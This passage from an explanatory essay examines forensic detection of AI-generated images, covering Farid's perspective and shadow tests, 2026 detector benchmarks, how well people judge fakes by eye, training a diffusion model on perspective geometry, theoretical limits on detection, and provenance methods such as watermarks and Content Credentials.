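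Because "no forensic technique is perfect", Farid also tested the picture's vanishing points and shadows, and PetaPixel reports that it failed both tests. Combining these cues makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Recompressing a file can destroy the noise pattern but leaves the straight edges of a room, which can be used to check vanishing points. A picture with no straight lines may still have telltale noise.

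The talk gives no error rate for the combination because it is a demonstration on a picture already known to be fake. An error rate is especially important for the noise cue. When Aniano Porcile and colleagues tested another team's detector based on Fourier patterns, it caught only 23.8% of the generated faces in their LinkedIn test, compared with a published rate of 90%. They suspected that their real photos were more varied than those in the original test.

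Farid's company, GetReal, sells a similar mixture of methods. Its *Why AI alone is not enough* describes using machine learning, signal processing, traditional forensics and file analysis together, with human experts for difficult cases, but gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much better the combination works than each method alone. Other researchers are trying to automate the choice of test. *FACT* (2026) presents an AI agent that decides, for each picture, whether to run another forensic tool or give a verdict.

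### How trained detectors perform in 2026

Recent tests confirm that trained detectors still do poorly on images from unfamiliar generators. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 23 ready-made detectors, without retraining, on images from 291 generators. The best detector averaged 75.0% accuracy across 12 datasets. Average accuracy was only 18–30% on images from Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7. Several of the researchers work for ScamAI, which sells a competing detector, but other groups have found similar weaknesses.

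Results are disappointing partly because detectors can score well on older benchmarks by using shortcuts, as they may have done with LinkedIn's faceless photos. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark overstates performance on everyday images. It also identifies a shortcut in the metadata of another test collection, Chameleon, that could let a detector succeed without examining the picture.

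Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They wrote prompts from real photographs, so that real and generated images would have similar subjects, and applied the same quality filters to both. For the hardest test, they chose closely matched images and applied up to five changes in sequence, such as blur and repeated compression. The best ready-made conventional detector had an AUC of 0.550, barely better than guessing, and the best one retrained on their data reached 0.752. The detector RINE fell from 0.973 on an older benchmark to 0.443. Altering the images also increased false alarms on real photographs.

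Much better results are possible with more computing power and newer training data. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with images from 42 generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2. The winning team's detector had an AUC of 0.997 on unaltered images and 0.972 on altered ones. The team had trained it on millions of images, including some from commercial generators such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, so the competition only partly tested it on unseen generators.

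The second-placed team scored almost the same with about a million training images. It lists none collected directly from commercial generators, although its public datasets may contain some. Its detector combined two networks, each with seven billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as LinkedIn's EfficientNet-B1. Training can therefore produce better detectors than the ready-made ones that performed poorly.

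Even an AUC of 0.972 may not be good enough for screening profiles, because AUC averages performance over every possible threshold. If the scores for real and generated pictures followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.997 would catch about 90% of fakes at a false positive rate of 0.5%, while one with an AUC of 0.972 would catch only about 55%. The actual scores may be distributed differently, so a platform would need to measure the true positive rate at its chosen threshold.

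False alarms are also a problem for commercial tools. In April and May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) tested five of them on 15 authentic news photographs related to the US–Iran war. Overall, the tools called the photos AI-generated 13% of the time, and ScamAI's tool did so for six of the 15. With so few photos, that tool's true error rate on similar pictures could plausibly range from about 16% to 68%. Even the low end would be more than 30 times the 0.5% false-alarm rate that LinkedIn's group allowed.

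## Do the physical clues last as image generators improve?

Farid recognised from the start that his perspective test might stop working. Google's generator Parti produced much more realistic pictures after its developers enlarged it from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In June 2022, Farid wrote that, given this trend, it "may just be a matter of time" before generators learned to keep perspective fully consistent. A month later, he thought it remained to be seen whether larger models would get lighting right, and recommended physics-based tests in the meantime.

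Farid also suggested that developers could keep the perspective test useful by deliberately adding slight perspective errors to their generators' images, since people rarely notice them. Like any perspective error, these would survive recompression. But they would have to be larger than the few pixels by which hand-marked lines normally miss each other. The scheme also needs the developers' cooperation, and anyone running an openly released model could leave the errors out.

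By 2023 Farid and his LinkedIn co-authors could see known flaws disappearing from generated images. They still defended detection, arguing that it makes faking harder. That is a more modest aim than catching every fake, and a detector can achieve it even if determined forgers get through.

### Looking and measuring in 2026

Farid's recent statements can seem contradictory because some are about judging a picture by eye and others are about measuring it. He is more pessimistic about judging by eye. In January 2026, on Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026), he described experiments from his laboratory in which participants did no better than chance on still images and could not recognise cloned voices. They were slightly better than chance on video, but he expected that advantage to disappear within six months.

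In a June essay for Business Insider, reposted as technewsforg33ks' *I've studied deepfakes for more than 25 years* (2026), Farid said that clips of 15 to 30 seconds had become hard to judge by eye, although a 30-minute high-definition video was probably not AI. The same month, a *New York Times* profile reported that he had stopped trusting his own eyes over the previous six months and was failing his own tests, according to a passage quoted by intercst in *World's Top Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*. According to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), he no longer trusts his eyes with either images or video.

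Farid remains much more confident about measurement. In the June essay, he distinguishes content that is "visually indistinguishable" from content that even a computer cannot distinguish, and says that the physics of generated material is still "subtly wrong". Longreads (2026) quotes him telling *Science* in the spring that "Shadows are amazing. Lighting is amazing. Geometry is amazing." According to the abstract of that *Science* profile, *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026), sophisticated fakes increasingly test this approach.

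Farid has said, however, that deepfakes now evade tools he created, according to the summary line of Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). The wording is the programme's, and it doesn't specify which tools. This could be consistent with the *New York Times* profile, in which he was still confident of solving almost any case, according to the extract in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026). His StyleGAN test had already missed nearly all Stable Diffusion faces in 2023, but an analyst using other methods could still have caught some of them.

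The *New York Times* extract also covers methods that don't work on still pictures. In a video, for instance, Farid can sometimes measure slight changes in skin colour as the heart pumps blood through the face. His confidence about "almost any" case is therefore weak evidence of how often shadows or vanishing points alone would expose a generated image.

Speed worries Farid more than accuracy. In the June essay, he says an analysis takes about an hour on average, and a post with a million views when the request arrives may have 10 million by the time a journalist publishes the answer. In October, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported his estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If that is even roughly right, analysts can examine only a tiny fraction of it by hand. Maiberg (2026), a journalist who specialises in the subject, says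 in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)* that he thinks he and his colleagues are "pretty good" at recognising generated images, but he calls Farid when unsure.

### What people can see unaided

The evidence on how well people detect fakes unaided supports Farid's pessimism. In 2022, he and Sophie Nightingale published two experiments on GAN faces. *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* describes how they matched each StyleGAN2 face with a real one of similar age, gender, race and overall appearance. In the first experiment, 315 participants each judged 128 faces, half of them real, and were right 48.2% of the time. In the second, 219 new participants learned to look for specific flaws and were told after each answer whether they were right. They were right 59.0% of the time.

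Farid suspected at the time that faces from diffusion models were slightly less realistic than GAN faces but would catch up. Later results for text-to-image generators fit that forecast. Epoch AI, a research group, found accuracy of 71% on early Midjourney images but 54% on images from models released since 2025.

Training may still help people detect generated faces. It improved their detection in a June 2026 study in the journal *PNAS*, and Pal (2026), in *What happens when AI detectors fail?*, reports researchers' view that structured training can make a dramatic difference. How long such gains last depends on what people learn to look for. The signs that Farid lists for StyleGAN faces include mismatched earrings, plain backgrounds and eyes in a fixed position. Diffusion models do not fix the position of the eyes, so learning to spot that sign does not help with their images.

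None of these experiments shows that generators have learned correct physics, because an image can fool almost everyone and still contain geometric errors that can be found with a ruler.

### Training a generator to draw correct perspective

The best evidence that developers can target a physical clue directly comes from a 2023 paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints*. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues cited the perspective errors Farid reported in 2022 and set out to correct them. They started with a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that takes a depth map as well as a prompt, and trained it further on 50,078 photographs of London with known vanishing points.

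Training a diffusion model ordinarily means reducing the error in its estimate of the noise in a picture. Nothing in that error refers to perspective. Upadhyay and colleagues added a second error that does. From each vanishing point v they drew a fan of lines across the picture. For line i, they added up how sharply the brightness changes from one side of the line to the other:

$$D_i(v,x)=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{line } i}\left|\mathbf d_i\cdot\mathbf G_x(p)\right|.$$

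Here **G**ₓ(p) is the brightness gradient of picture x at pixel p, and **d**ᵢ is a direction perpendicular to the line. An edge that points exactly at v lies along one line of the fan and gives that line a high total, while an edge that misses v crosses several lines and spreads its contribution among them.

During training, the model reconstructs a real photograph x from a noisy version. If x̂ is the reconstruction, and the photograph has n vanishing points, the added error is

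$$L_{\text{persp}}=\frac1n\sum_{v}\left\lVert D(v,\hat x)-D(v,x)\right\rVert^2 .$$

The researchers multiplied this by 0.01 and added it to the usual error, so the model had to both remove the noise and reproduce the photograph's pattern of converging edges.

Fifty participants then ranked 80 sets of three images by realism. Each set contained a real photograph, a picture from the original model and one from the new model. Participants ranked the new model's picture above the original's 69.6% of the time. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.93 for the new model and 2.44 for the original, which leaves about 1.63 for the real photographs. In a second comparison, the new model won 67.5% of the time against a version trained on the same London photographs but without the perspective error, so the extra photographs cannot explain most of the preference.

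Participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' study preferred the corrected pictures, whereas Farid's idea of adding deliberate errors assumed that viewers would not mind them. However, the participants may have been reacting to bent lines and garbled windows, which the new model also reduced, rather than to the position of a vanishing point.

The evidence for better geometry is weaker than the evidence for greater realism. Upadhyay and colleagues draw lines over sample pictures to show that the new model's edges converge more accurately, but they do not report how many pixels the lines miss by on average. They also checked the geometry indirectly by using generated pictures to train a program that estimates distances in photographs. On a standard set of driving scenes, the program's error fell from 5.03 to 4.77 after training on pictures from the original model, and to 4.67 with pictures from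 the new one, so most of the gain came from having more pictures of any kind.

The depth map also makes the task easier, since a generator working from a prompt alone has to invent the room. Even so, the experiment shows how a forensic rule can become a training target. If an analyst can calculate how far a picture departs from the rule, a developer may be able to penalise a generator for the same departure during training.

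Shadows and reflections are harder to penalise in this way because both tests depend on matched points. In *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*, Farid writes that a person can match the points easily but that the matching cannot yet be automated. The same difficulty keeps developers from including the tests in the training error. However, *MirrorVerse* improved reflections without any explicit rule about converging lines, so developers do have another method.

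### Lighting in current models

The most precise recent measurements of physical consistency concern lighting in edited photographs. For *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) photographed indoor scenes with a particular light on and then off, collecting about 1,000 pairs. They asked image-editing models to make the same change and compared the results with the real photographs. Their scores compensate for differences unrelated to the light, such as a shift in white balance. They also marked regions such as cast shadows and metal surfaces to score them separately.

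The models differed considerably in quality, but the best were "remarkably consistent with real-world physics". All of them made more errors in parts of the room that received little of the light. This test is stricter than Farid's with the garden spheres, because each edited picture can be compared with a photograph of the correct result.

The findings weaken the claim that AI has no usable grasp of light. According to the November 2025 description of a NOVA interview with Farid, Metacast's *How to Detect Deepfakes* (2025), the key to detection lies in aspects of the physical world "not yet known" to AI. The best editing models have evidently learned a good deal about one such aspect, how light spreads through a room.

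An editing model, however, starts with a real photograph, which already has correct perspective and often shadows and reflections from the room's other lights. A text-to-image generator has to create all of these and make them consistent. A forensic test also needs only one clear contradiction, and an image with a good average score may still contain one. Dimly lit regions may be a promising place to look for errors, but noise and compression make these regions hard to measure.

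Neither the London experiment nor the lighting benchmark measures how often a current text-to-image generator fails Farid's own tests. His result of 25 failures out of 25 is for DALL·E 2 in 2022 and cannot be applied to the generators of 2026. Good scores in relighting a real room do not show that those generators would pass.

### Must detection eventually fail?

A short mathematical argument suggests that any detector that examines only the picture must fail in the end. Suppose a detector flags some set of possible pictures, with true positive rate T and false positive rate F. Let δ be the largest difference between the two rates that any choice of set could produce. Then for every detector,

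$$T\le F+\delta .$$

If generated pictures come to match the statistical distribution of real photographs exactly, δ (the distance between the two distributions) is zero, and no detector can do better than guessing. Detection becomes impractical well before that. When δ is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of real photographs can catch at most 10.5% of fakes, however it is designed.

The inequality is certain, but the conclusion also depends on assumptions. One is that generators will match real photographs in every respect, including details that no viewer notices. Customers pay for pictures that look right, so developers have little reason to correct the remaining invisible errors unless forgers or researchers demand it. Another assumption is that the detector has only the picture. An investigator may also have the original file, other photographs of the same event or a map of the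 street.

The third assumption is that the forger uses whatever the generator produces. But someone who knows the vanishing-point test can make a hundred pictures and publish one that passes. Farid makes the related point in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that a person faking a file can work on it all day, while someone impersonating another person on a video call has to produce the fake in real time. He therefore expects detection to become reliable for live calls before it does for files.

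A physical clue becomes less useful long before it disappears. Suppose, for illustration, that careful analysts wrongly fail 1% of real photographs on the perspective test. The table shows how the meaning of a result changes as fewer generated pictures contain a detectable error.

| Generated pictures that fail | Failing: how many times likelier for a fake than a real photo | Passing: how many times as likely for a fake as for a real photo |
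|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.99 |

As generators improve, passing a physical test becomes weaker evidence that a picture is real. A pass is fairly good evidence when 90% of fakes fail, but almost none when only 10% do. A failure remains useful for longer, provided that false alarms are rare. The false positive rate, which is missing from Farid's 2022 study, therefore matters more as generators improve. Smaller errors are also harder to interpret, because an analyst can easily tell an 80-pixel miss from careless marking but may not be able to do the same for a five-pixel miss.

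Farid's account of his casework suggests that a physical error can still settle a case even if it occurs in only a few fakes. In the June essay, he says that once he finds something physically wrong he is more or less done, but if repeated tests find nothing, he can conclude only that he found nothing. He tells Scientific American that when he testifies in court, he shows the specific artefact he looked for and found, because a judge should not have to take a computer's output on trust.

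Using several tests catches more fakes but also raises more false alarms. If three independent tests each catch 10% of generated pictures and wrongly flag 1% of real photographs, then treating a failure on any of them as suspicious catches 27% of the fakes and wrongly flags about 3% of the real photographs. A picture that fails two tests is far more suspicious than one that fails a single test. At these rates, a fake is 100 times more likely than a real photograph to fail both of two given tests.

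These gains depend on the tests failing independently. A generator with a better internal representation of space might lose its perspective, shadow and reflection errors together.

### What provenance records can establish

The argument about δ does not apply to provenance records, because they add information that is not in the scene. In testimony to Congress, Farid (2019) proposed that recording devices extract a digital signature from each photograph or video, sign it cryptographically and store it on a secure server or shared ledger. Since June 2023 he has also advised the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes a technical standard for provenance records.

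His article on passive and active forensics describes two further tools, watermarks and fingerprints. To add a simple invisible watermark, a program adjusts every tenth pixel so that its brightness, a whole number from 0 to 255, is even. If odd and even values were equally common and independent, the chance that 40 chosen pixels in an unmarked picture were all even would be less than one in a trillion. But resizing the picture blends neighbouring pixels and destroys the pattern. Better watermarks survive resizing, though Farid warns that a determined attacker may still remove them.

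A fingerprint, or perceptual hash, is a short code that the creator calculates from a picture's content and stores separately in a ledger. A platform can later calculate the code for an uploaded copy and look for a match. Removing a watermark from the picture does not remove the ledger entry. But a match is possible only if somebody registered the picture, so fingerprints cannot identify a new fake from a generator that keeps no ledger.

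Content Credentials attach a signed history to an image file. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the content and that nobody has altered it since. If the key belongs to a camera, this is good evidence that the camera recorded the picture. If it belongs to an image generator, the record can identify the picture as AI-generated without anyone having to measure shadows.

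A signature cannot establish that a picture is truthful. Farid notes that these methods label content without assessing its truth or value. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a generated image, and a careless or dishonest signer can attach a false description. The system also depends on platforms to preserve and respect the marks, and on browsers to display them.

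A missing camera record is stronger evidence that an image is fake when more honest photographers use the system. Suppose no fakes carry a valid record. If only 5% of real photographs have one, a fake is just 1.05 times as likely as a real photograph to lack one, so a missing record barely raises suspicion. If 95% of real photographs had one, a fake would be 20 times as likely as a real photograph to lack one.
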